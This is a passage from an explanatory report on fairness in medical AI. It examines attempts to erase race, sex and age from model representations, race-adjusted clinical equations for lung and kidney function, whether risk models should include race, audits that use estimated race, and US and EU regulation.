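Deleting individual features is even less effective. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues ranked the features of two chest X-ray models by how much they contributed to predicting patients' demographics. They deleted up to half of the features, starting with the most informative, and retrained the classifiers. The AUC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and the results for age, ethnicity and insurance barely changed. Each feature contains a little of the demographic information, so the remaining half is enough to recover it. Disease predictions also stayed stable, which suggests that the features are highly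 redundant for more than demographics.

### Moving the attribute into a separate part

*Disentangling* keeps the attribute but confines it to one part of the representation, so the developer can keep or discard that part. Liao and colleagues built STEER, a disentangling model for hospital records, from a *variational autoencoder*. An autoencoder compresses data into a code and learns to rebuild the data from the code. A variational autoencoder gives each patient a probability distribution over codes, and its training penalizes distributions that differ greatly from a standard bell curve.

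STEER splits the code into a sensitive part *b*, with one number per hour for each attribute, and a remainder *z*. Training maximizes

L = (β/T) · {E[log p(x | z, b)] − KL[q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b)]}
 + α · E[log p(a | b)]
 − γ · KL[q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ q(bⱼ)]
 − θ · L_task

where *T* is the length of the stay in hours, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The four terms have different purposes:

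- **Reconstruction** rewards codes from which the model can rebuild the patient's measurements and keeps the codes near the bell curve. Its weight β was only 0.0001.
- **Prediction of the attribute** rewards *b* for revealing sex, age or race.
- **Separation** penalizes any statistical dependence between *b* and *z*. An adversary estimates this dependence during training.
- **The clinical task** penalizes errors in the SOFA forecast, which the model makes from *z* alone.

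The table shows the results when STEER separated one attribute at a time. The comparison values come from the ordinary classifier of the raw measurements and the ordinary convolutional network, which had a typical SOFA error of 1.69 points.

| Attribute | AUC from *b* | AUC from raw series | Share of raw AUC | SOFA error from *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.817 | 0.857 | 95.3% | 1.75 (+3.6%) |
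| Age | 0.841 | 0.876 | 96.0% | 1.73 (+2.4%) |
| Race | 0.755 | 0.833 | 90.6% | 1.76 (+4.1%) |

*b* kept only 77 percent of the raw classifier's margin for race, measured from the chance level instead of from zero. When STEER separated all three attributes at once, the SOFA error rose to 1.90 points at the lowest α and to 2.91 at the highest, and the AUCs for sex and age were lower than when it separated each one alone.

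However, the published results don't show that *z* is free of race, as blinding requires. Liao and colleagues tested whether *b* predicts the attribute and whether *z* predicts SOFA, but reported no test of whether *z* predicts sex, age or race. A model that copied race into *b* and also left it in *z* could pass both tests.

The separation term discourages such copies but can't rule them out. Making *z* independent of *b* keeps out of *z* only the information that *b* has captured. For race, *b* reaches an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.833 for the raw measurements, and no term in the objective keeps the remaining information out of *z*. Liao and colleagues already had the labels to train a probe on *z*, which would show whether that information is there.

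*On the Difficulty of Disentangling Race in Representations of Clinical Notes* tests whether race can still be recovered from representations of clinical text after attempts to remove it. The researchers used MIMIC-III notes on Black and White patients and three language models, which had to recognize eight common conditions. They tried a variational autoencoder, gradient reversal, and a method that searches for a subnetwork with clinical content but no information about race. They then probed for race in the part of the representation that should have been free of it.

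The search for a subnetwork failed. The other two methods made race somewhat harder to predict, but the models became significantly worse at recognizing the conditions. The probe's test set had only about 100 patients, so the scores for race are imprecise, although all three language models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that if a clinical concept is associated with race, an encoder that represents the concept will also reveal race, and one that leaves it out will be less accurate.

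### Why erasing race also erases illness

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, give a general argument for this trade-off. If a representation contains no information about race, its distribution is the same in every racial group, and so is the distribution of anything the model computes from it. Complete erasure therefore enforces demographic parity, meaning that the model flags the same share of patients in every group, even if the groups have different rates of disease.

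At Cedars-Sinai, where 41 percent of Black patients and 25 percent of White patients had kidney disease, removing all information about race from the representation would cause errors. A perfect model would flag exactly those shares, and its answers alone would predict race with an AUC of 0.58. Without any information about race in the representation, the model must flag the same share of both groups, say 33 percent. At best, for every 100 patients of each race, it then misses 8 of the 41 Black patients with kidney disease and flags 8 healthy White patients.

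If the model flags the same share *s* of each group, its error rate is at least |*s* − 0.41| among Black patients and at least |*s* − 0.25| among White patients. For any *s*, the two error rates add up to at least 0.16, the difference in prevalence. Petersen and colleagues attribute this result to Zhao and Gordon.

Linear erasure is less drastic because it equalizes only the groups' averages, but it has a similar effect. Suppose a blinded model's risk score is 2 standard deviations higher in patients with kidney disease than in those without, and equally ill patients get the same scores on average whatever their race. Black patients' average score is then higher by (0.41 − 0.25) × 2, or 0.32 standard deviations, because more of them are ill. Linear erasure removes this difference. If the score is still 2 standard deviations higher in ill patients than in healthy ones within each group, Black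 patients must now score 0.32 standard deviations lower on average than equally ill White patients.

| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| White patients with the disease, flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Black patients with the disease, flagged | 80% | 70% |
| White patients without it, flagged | 12% | 12% |
| Black patients without it, flagged | 12% | 7% |

(The scores are normally distributed, and the threshold is set to flag 80 percent of White patients with the disease.)

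When the groups are equal in size, the erasure lowers the overall AUC only from 0.92 to 0.91, so a developer who checks nothing else would think it had done almost no harm. But the original model treated equally ill patients alike, while the edited one misses more disease in the group where disease is more common. Petersen and colleagues likewise point out that if groups differ in their illnesses, an encoder can make their representations match only by treating similar patients from different groups differently.

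One refinement is to hide race only among patients with the same outcome, so that survivors look alike across groups and so do patients who die. This implies equalized odds and allows disease rates to differ between groups, but except in special cases, the resulting score can't also be calibrated within each group. The method also ignores differences in severity. If Black patients with kidney disease tend to reach the hospital at a later stage, making the two groups of sick patients look alike gives a severe case in one group the same representation as a milder case in the other.

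Petersen and colleagues add that erasure holds only for the data on which it was checked. A representation that hides race in Boston may reveal it at a hospital with a different mix of patients. They also suggest that encoding an attribute can be an advantage, because a network may learn to represent the aspects of sex or ethnicity relevant to a task on a continuous scale. That might suit nonbinary or mixed-race patients better than fixed categories do, but whether networks learn such useful representations is an open question.

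Their argument is mostly theoretical and concerns strict invariance. They accept that milder methods, which only discourage a network from encoding an attribute more strongly than necessary, may help. The size of the problem depends on how much disease rates differ between groups. If the rates were equal, the bound of 0.16 would be zero and only the objection about severity would remain.

### Leakage among patients with the same diagnosis

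Linear erasure can also leave the attribute recoverable among patients who share a diagnosis. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that, for example, a linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across a dataset of people in various professions but still predict it among the nurses.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this *conditional leakage*, meaning what a representation reveals about an attribute beyond what the diagnosis already does. They studied photographs of celebrities' faces and 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The sensitive attribute in the X-rays was the presence of a chest tube, which is a sign of treatment rather than a demographic trait, and the diagnosis was a collapsed lung. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 percent of X-rays with a tube, compared with 11 percent of those without.

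The researchers applied LEACE to the features RAD-DINO extracted from the X-rays. Their own variant, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis.

| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
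| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theory guarantees. On new patients, its AUC was 0.804. The tube could still be recovered among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, so the diagnosis does not fully explain the result. This comparison is needed because the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886.

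LEACE also made the diagnosis less accurate, as expected from the kidney example. Before erasure, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.949 for distinguishing X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a tube from X-rays with neither. After erasure, the AUC was 0.614. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. The neural network lost much less accuracy, because LEACE makes information unavailable to linear classifiers without destroying it.

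He and colleagues prove that if the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal of the disease. A developer who wants to keep that signal has to choose where to hide the attribute. TC-LEACE hides it within each diagnosis, so it kept most of the linear classifier's accuracy but left the tube easier to predict across all patients. Neither method stopped nonlinear classifiers from predicting the tube.

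Subtracting the attribute by regression, as Kim and colleagues did, made leakage worse. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear classifier's AUC for detecting the tube was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the unedited features. This is probably because the method shifts each X-ray's features according to whether it shows a tube. Most of that shift reflects the difference between collapsed and healthy lungs, so within a diagnosis it adds a new marker of the tube.

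The chest tube is an extreme case, with a difference in disease rates of 77 percentage points, compared with 16 points for race and kidney disease in the example above. The face photographs included 85 pairs of traits, most of them weakly associated. There, the loss of AUC from comparisons between groups averaged only 0.011 to 0.014 for linear classifiers, but conditional leakage remained high, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90. For weakly associated attributes, the main problem with linear erasure is therefore the information it fails to remove. One limitation of the X-ray results is that only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

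### The best case for removal

Removal makes most sense when the link between the attribute and the label has no medical basis, as in the painkiller example from the previous section. Hiding race from the model then removes no medically useful information. If erasure lowered the AUC for race from 0.83 to 0.60, *S* would fall from 0.33 to 0.03 in groups of equal size, and the model would repeat 3 percent of the disparity instead of 33 percent. The best possible probe would have to score no higher than 0.60, since a model can use information about race that a weak probe fails to detect.

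Removing the attribute can also help when a network relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained thousands of X-ray networks, and choosing the one that encoded the attribute least worked comparatively well at new hospitals, which may be for this reason.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, which tested three imaging models on lung CT scans. Across the models, classifiers missed disease in 63 to 80 percent of affected patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31 to 41 percent of those aged 75 to 90. For one model, MedImageInsight, adversarial training against age cut this gap from 33.3 to 6.9 percentage points and lowered AUC by only 0.011. No other remedy in the benchmark narrowed the gaps without a greater loss of accuracy.

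For another model, BiomedCLIP, the effect was unreliable (p ≥ 0.12). The researchers suggest that its features are not rich enough to separate age from disease. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, a companion report on the same benchmark, gives this some support, because it found that BiomedCLIP's AUC among younger patients was only 0.508, so the model could hardly tell sick patients from healthy ones. Hiding age from such a model can change how many young patients it flags, but it doesn't help the model identify which of them are sick. Even for MedImageInsight, the smaller gap could mean that the model misses fewer young patients, more old ones, or both, and only the separate error rates would show which.

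*AdFair-CLIP* (2025) also reports that adversarial training made chest X-ray models fairer while preserving their diagnostic performance. These models learn from images paired with written reports. Applying the adversary to the image and text features together improved both fairness and diagnosis more than applying it to the image features alone. This suggests that written reports can carry demographic information without stating it, as the nursing notes did.

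A hospital that shares representations for one approved purpose has a good privacy reason to remove whatever that purpose doesn't require. It would need to test the exact vector it shares, as Liu and colleagues advise, and use nonlinear probes on patients with the same diagnosis.

Linear erasure would be easy to try on the mortality networks that Liao and colleagues trained, because it requires no retraining. The researchers could equalize the average representations of Black and White patients, either overall or only among patients with the same outcome. They could then leave the final layer unchanged and compare how many deaths the model misses in each group after each edit. If equalizing within outcomes narrowed the gap in missed deaths and equalizing overall widened it, the results would suggest that the model had relied on race beyond the difference in death rates, and that hiding race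 completely would harm the group with more deaths.

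## Including or omitting the attribute in clinical practice, audits and law

Many clinical formulas take race as an input, so doctors had to choose whether to use it long before neural networks. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Since 2019, medical societies have reconsidered many of these and removed race from the formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean section. The formulas are simple enough that one can see which patients a change affects and whether it raises or lowers their estimates.

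### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can force out in one second. Tall people have bigger lungs, so doctors compare the result with the volume expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative published in 2012 also used race, and predicted a lower volume for Black patients than for White patients. The 2022 version, GLI-Global, does not use race, and its developers weighted the data so that four racial groups counted equally. The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society now recommend GLI-Global for everyone.

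Suppose the 2012 equations predict 4.0 liters for a White man and 3.4 liters for a Black man of the same age and height, and GLI-Global predicts 3.77 liters for both. A Black man who blows out 2.9 liters drops from 85 to 77 percent of the predicted volume. A White man who blows out 3.1 liters rises from 78 to 82 percent. If the cutoff is 80 percent, the Black man now counts as impaired and the White man no longer does.

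*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao and colleagues, 2024) estimated that removing race from the equations could reclassify breathing impairment in 12.5 million Americans. Diagnoses of impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141 percent among Black people and fall by 69 percent among White people.

An equation without race still contains an assumption about it. In the example, GLI-Global closes 0.37 of the 0.6 liters between the two older values:

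(3.77 − 3.4) / (4.0 − 3.4) = 62 percent

Assuming that the gap in lung function between racial groups comes partly from harmful conditions, such as pollution and dangerous work, and partly from harmless differences in build, Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that GLI-Global in effect treats 62 percent of the gap as harm for Black adults in a US health survey. Earlier research led by Adibi attributed only 26.3 percent to social conditions, though that estimate may be too low because a survey can't measure every harmful exposure. But the 62 percent has no medical basis, because it is a by-product of giving each group equal weight in GLI-Global.

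Removing race from the equation also made the final score more informative about race. The 2012 equations compared patients with their own group, so healthy Black and White people had similar scores on average. With GLI-Global, Black patients score lower. The single standard has better support for medical care, because several studies found that a given lung volume implied about the same risk of death in Black and White patients. But the lower scores can exclude Black applicants from jobs that require healthy lungs, such as firefighting. US regulators required race adjustment in the cotton industry in 1978 to prevent such exclusion.

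Comparing the equations by AUC does not show which is better. Among people with lung disease or at risk of it, scores from the 2012 equations predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.604, compared with 0.640 for scores from GLI-Global. But an absurd equation that predicted the same volume for everyone, regardless of age, sex and height, reached 0.787. Without an adjustment for age, the score partly reflects a person's age, which predicts death.

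### Kidney function

Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, which healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A result below 60 (in milliliters per minute, scaled to a standard body size) that lasts three months indicates chronic kidney disease. The 2009 version of the usual equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. In 2021 researchers fitted a new version without race, which a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended. For men with creatinine (Cr) above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the two versions are:

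2009: 141 × (Cr/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: 142 × (Cr/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

| 60-year-old man | 2009 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, creatinine 1.4 | 63 | 58 |
| Not Black, creatinine 1.3 | 59 | 63 |

The Black man's result now falls in the range for kidney disease, and the other man's no longer does. The change also affects transplants, because US patients can start accumulating waiting time once their result falls to 20. The old multiplier delayed that point for Black patients, and in 2023 the national transplant network required hospitals to correct those patients' waiting times.

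Kidney function has an advantage over lung function as a test case, because researchers can measure it directly and check the estimates. Inker and colleagues (2021) did so in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. Positive errors in the table mean the kidneys appear healthier than they are.

| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, not Black |
|---|---|---|
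| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The old equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients, which hid some disease. The new one underestimates their kidney function by about as much and overestimates everyone else's, which also hides some disease. The difference between the groups' errors therefore grew from 3.2 to 7.5. An estimate that is too high is more harmful than one that is too low for patients who need a transplant, but less harmful for patients who need a drug that doctors withhold from people with weak kidneys.

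Deleting the multiplier would have given Black patients less accurate estimates than refitting the equation. A better remedy was to also measure cystatin C, a substance in the blood that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Equations that combined the two and left out race were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups.

### Why two calculators kept race

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons kept race in its surgical risk calculators, and the International Osteoporosis Foundation defended its use in FRAX, which estimates fracture risk. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, both organizations considered removing race unfair to underserved patients because it would have reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others.

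When a risk calculator omits race, its predictions can lose the most accuracy for minority patients. Suppose that, among patients with the same other inputs, 3 percent of Black patients and 2 percent of White patients die after an operation, and one patient in ten is Black. A calculator without race predicts a 2.1 percent risk of death for all of them. That is 0.1 percentage points too high for White patients but 0.9 points too low for Black patients, who might then agree to surgery without knowing their actual risk.

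With fractures, the difference is reversed. The US version of FRAX gives a Black woman less than half the risk of a White woman with the same answers, so a calculator that averaged across races would recommend treatment to more Black women and fewer White women. Supporters of race-specific FRAX think this would overtreat Black women and undertreat White women. Critics worry that the low estimate keeps Black women who need treatment from getting it. Similarly, a higher estimate of surgical risk may discourage surgeons from operating on Black patients, even if the extra deaths result from worse hospitals. Accuracy on past patients can't resolve the critics' objection, because those patients' outcomes were affected by the care they received.

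### Machine-learning models with and without race

Two studies of patient records got opposite results from leaving race out. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained models on admission information from 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes for opioid addiction between 2015 and 2019. The models predicted which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them extra support. The table gives results for the most accurate model, which used gradient-boosted decision trees. A false alarm is a patient the model flagged who did not drop out.

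| Version | False alarms, White | False alarms, Black | Dropouts found, White | Dropouts found, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 30.1% | 56.9% | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Without race | 31.9% | 47.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Reweighted training | 33.7% | 36.9% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| Separate cutoffs by race | 37.1% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 61.7% |

Leaving race out lowered the AUC only from 0.689 to 0.688 and narrowed the gap in false alarms from 26.8 to 15.6 points. Race therefore added almost nothing to overall accuracy but greatly affected who was flagged. More than half of the gap remained, probably because other inputs acted as proxies. Among patients with false alarms, Black patients were older and more often unemployed than White patients, and far fewer of them injected drugs.

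The two methods that used race labels to correct the model narrowed the gap much further. One of them, reweighting, gives more influence during training to combinations of race and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. Reweighting also reduced the share of Black dropouts the model flagged from 79 to 61 percent. Black patients may have lost more than they gained if a flag leads to a reminder call or help with transport, but they may be better off if it leads to closer surveillance.

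The outcome label complicates the comparison. Wang and colleagues counted patients whose treatment ended because they went to jail as not having dropped out. If Black patients' treatment ended this way more often, some of the false alarms about them reflect arrests rather than mistakes about their commitment to treatment.

Removing age from the same model had the opposite effect to removing race. The false-alarm rate among patients over 55 rose from 41 to 48 percent, and the widest gap between age groups nearly doubled, from 9.6 to 18.2 points. Other inputs apparently made older patients look more likely to drop out than they were, and including age corrected part of the error.

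Khor and colleagues (2023) found a similar benefit from including race and ethnicity when predicting whether colorectal cancer would return after treatment. Their study, *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors*, covered 4,230 patients in a Southern California health system. Without race and ethnicity, the model missed 12.0 percent of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1 percent among White patients. Including them changed these rates to 9.2 percent for Hispanic patients and 7.9 percent for White patients.

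The gap shrank from 8.9 to 1.3 points, mostly because the model became 4.8 points worse for White patients, while it improved by 2.8 points for Hispanic patients. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 6.0 to 18.6 percent for the first Hispanic figure. Even so, the study gives a clear reason not to assume that omitting the attribute protects minorities.

The two studies disagree partly because they emphasize different errors. If including race raises a group's risk scores, the model misses fewer cases in that group but produces more false alarms. Wang and colleagues focused on false alarms and found that including race hurt Black patients, while Khor and colleagues focused on missed recurrences and found that it helped Hispanic patients. A developer therefore has to decide which error does more harm before choosing whether to include race.

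### Arguments for and against explicit race

The strongest objection to using race is that it makes a social category look like a fact about the body. Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation physician, used spirometer readings to claim that Black people's lungs were deficient by 20 percent. Modern race correction of lung function has a different purpose, but it can still lead a doctor to accept damage from pollution as normal for a Black patient. It also requires assigning each patient to a single race, which works poorly for people of mixed ancestry. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that recorded race is wrong more often for non-White patients, which makes the correction least reliable for the people it is supposed to help.

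The main argument for using race is that leaving it out does not remove the differences in health and care that it stands for. If the other inputs fail to capture those differences, a model without race makes inaccurate predictions for at least one group, usually the smaller one, as in the surgical example. Were and colleagues recommend including race only when it improves fairness and the developers understand what it represents in their data.

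They also recommend asking whether more specific information could replace the attribute. In one model they cite, adding data such as income, education and language improved predictions of death in hospital for Black patients. Cystatin C played a similar role in estimating kidney function. This is the most attractive solution where the data exist, but hospital records often lack them, and social data can also be sensitive.

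Patients seem less opposed to the explicit use of race than many professionals are. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries that Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe, 75 percent were comfortable with race or ethnicity in clinical calculators, 47 percent were comfortable with postal codes, and 13 percent agreed that doctors should never use race. In another survey, of 66 US lung specialists, 64 percent preferred the race-averaged equations and 9 percent preferred the race-specific ones. Public comfort with race doesn't make a formula accurate, but it weakens the case for replacing race with a geographic proxy to make the formula less offensive to patients.

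Unlike short formulas, neural networks can infer much about race from their other inputs, so neither side's argument applies neatly to them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested the consequences by deliberately damaging seven datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's labels, and strengthened or weakened the proxies. On undamaged test data, strong proxies combined with biased labels could do far more harm than a shortage of training examples. This fits the earlier formula, Δ · S, for how much of a disparity a blinded model repeats.

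### Why auditors need group labels

Checking a blinded model for subgroup gaps requires group labels. Without them, some serious failures cannot be detected. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and a hospital compares two models.

| | Missed in A | Missed in B | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 117 of 900 (13%) | 13 of 100 (13%) | 130 |
| Model 2 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 130 |

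Both models miss 13 percent of cases overall. An auditor who has only the predictions and diagnoses cannot tell the models apart, although a patient in group B is three times as likely to go undiagnosed with the second model. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the bias in the cost algorithm because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

The hospital also needs enough patients in each group. With 100 sick patients in group B, a measured miss rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. In a hospital with only ten such patients, the margin is about 30 points, and the audit could easily overlook the problem.

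### When auditors have to guess race

Many organizations don't have race labels, so they estimate them. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname *s* with their neighborhood *g*. It calculates the probability of each racial group *r* as

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group that lives in that neighborhood. Researchers developed the method to study disparities in health care. It assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within a racial group, which is often false because relatives tend to live near one another.

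Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examined the consequences with car-insurance prices in North Carolina, where they could compare estimated race with the race voters had reported. They prove that each estimated group's result is a mixture of the true groups' results. The same arithmetic applies to missed diagnoses. Suppose an estimate correctly labels 70 of the 100 patients in group B and 870 of the 900 in group A, an accuracy of 94 percent. If the mislabeled patients are typical of their true groups, the second model's results look like this:

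- The 100 patients labeled B include 70 from B, of whom the model misses 28, and 30 from A, of whom it misses 3. The apparent miss rate is 31 percent.
- The 900 patients labeled A include 870 from A, of whom the model misses 87, and 30 from B, of whom it misses 12. The apparent miss rate is 11 percent.

The measured gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, even though the labels are right for 94 percent of patients. Errors in recorded race can also shrink it. With the error rates Klinger and colleagues found in hospital records, the 30-point gap would appear as 25.

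But mislabeled patients are often not typical. Patients from group A whom the method labels as B may live in the same poor neighborhoods as group B and have the same trouble getting care. Suppose the model misses 12 of the 30 patients from A labeled B, and only 3 of the 30 patients from B labeled A. The totals for the true groups are unchanged, but the apparent miss rates become 49 and 9 percent, and the gap grows to 40 points. Xin and colleagues found that errors in estimated race depended on neighborhood conditions and could make a disparity look smaller or larger than it was. An auditor can't correct the result from the labels' average accuracy alone.

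Estimating race from the model's own inputs would be especially misleading. In the earlier painkiller example, with an AUC for race of 0.83 and groups of equal size, a blinded model reproduced 3.3 points of the doctors' 10-point gap. If an auditor sorted patients by whether their inputs suggested they were Black, the model's gap would appear to be 5 points, because the same inputs that lowered a patient's prediction would also determine the race assigned to that patient.

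The size of the distortion will differ in hospitals, because insurance prices are not medical predictions. Asking patients to report their race is still the safest way to get labels for an audit. If that is impossible, testing the estimated labels on a sample of patients who have reported their race would at least show whether errors in the labels are related to the model's mistakes.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

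No major US or EU rule on medical AI treats leaving out a protected attribute as sufficient proof of fairness, but one US rule gives hospitals a reason to prefer it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals. Its rule on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210, covers everything from paper formulas to neural networks. The version in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online edition of its regulations, was current to July 16, 2026. It has three parts:

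- (a) Hospitals must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools.
- (b) They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these attributes.
- (c) For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

The ban in part (a) applies whether or not a model receives race. Parts (b) and (c), which took effect in May 2025, apply only if the model's inputs include attributes such as race, sex or age. On a plain reading, they don't cover a blinded network like those of Liao and colleagues, even though a probe could recover all three attributes from it. A hospital could avoid the duty to look for problems by buying a blinded model. This loophole is limited in practice because most clinical models use age or sex, and part (c) then requires the hospital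 to reduce the risk of discrimination in general.

A separate change has probably weakened legal protection against blinded models. According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a final rule in 2026 that ended the use of *disparate impact* under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, color and national origin. A policy has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. A blinded model that disadvantages Black patients through proxies is a typical example. Section 1557 relies on Title VI both to ban racial discrimination and to enforce that ban, so regulators may now find it harder to act against such a model without evidence of intent. Age, sex and disability fall under other laws.

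Since January 2025, federal rules (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)) have required developers of certified health-record software to let users see how any predictive model they supply with it works. The required information includes whether the model uses race, ethnicity, sex or date of birth, how the developer tried to make the output fair, and the results of any fairness tests. A developer can't comply just by stating that race is absent, but the rules set no minimum level of fairness. In December 2025 HHS proposed ending the requirement for these disclosures, often called model cards, so hospitals can't count on vendors continuing to provide them.

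Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act is the most direct legal recognition that auditors need protected attributes. It lets providers of high-risk systems process data on racial or ethnic origin, which European data protection law otherwise restricts, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, document why they need it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Age and sex are not in the specially protected categories, so auditing for them doesn't depend on this exception.

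The AI Act also requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that it doesn't define how to do this in practice. A provider that only deletes the race column would have a weak case that it had examined its data for bias.

The original timetable applied the high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027 and to a few other health uses, such as emergency triage, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to August 2028 and December 2027, respectively, and extending the permission in Article 10(5) to systems that are not high-risk. On either timetable, the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026.
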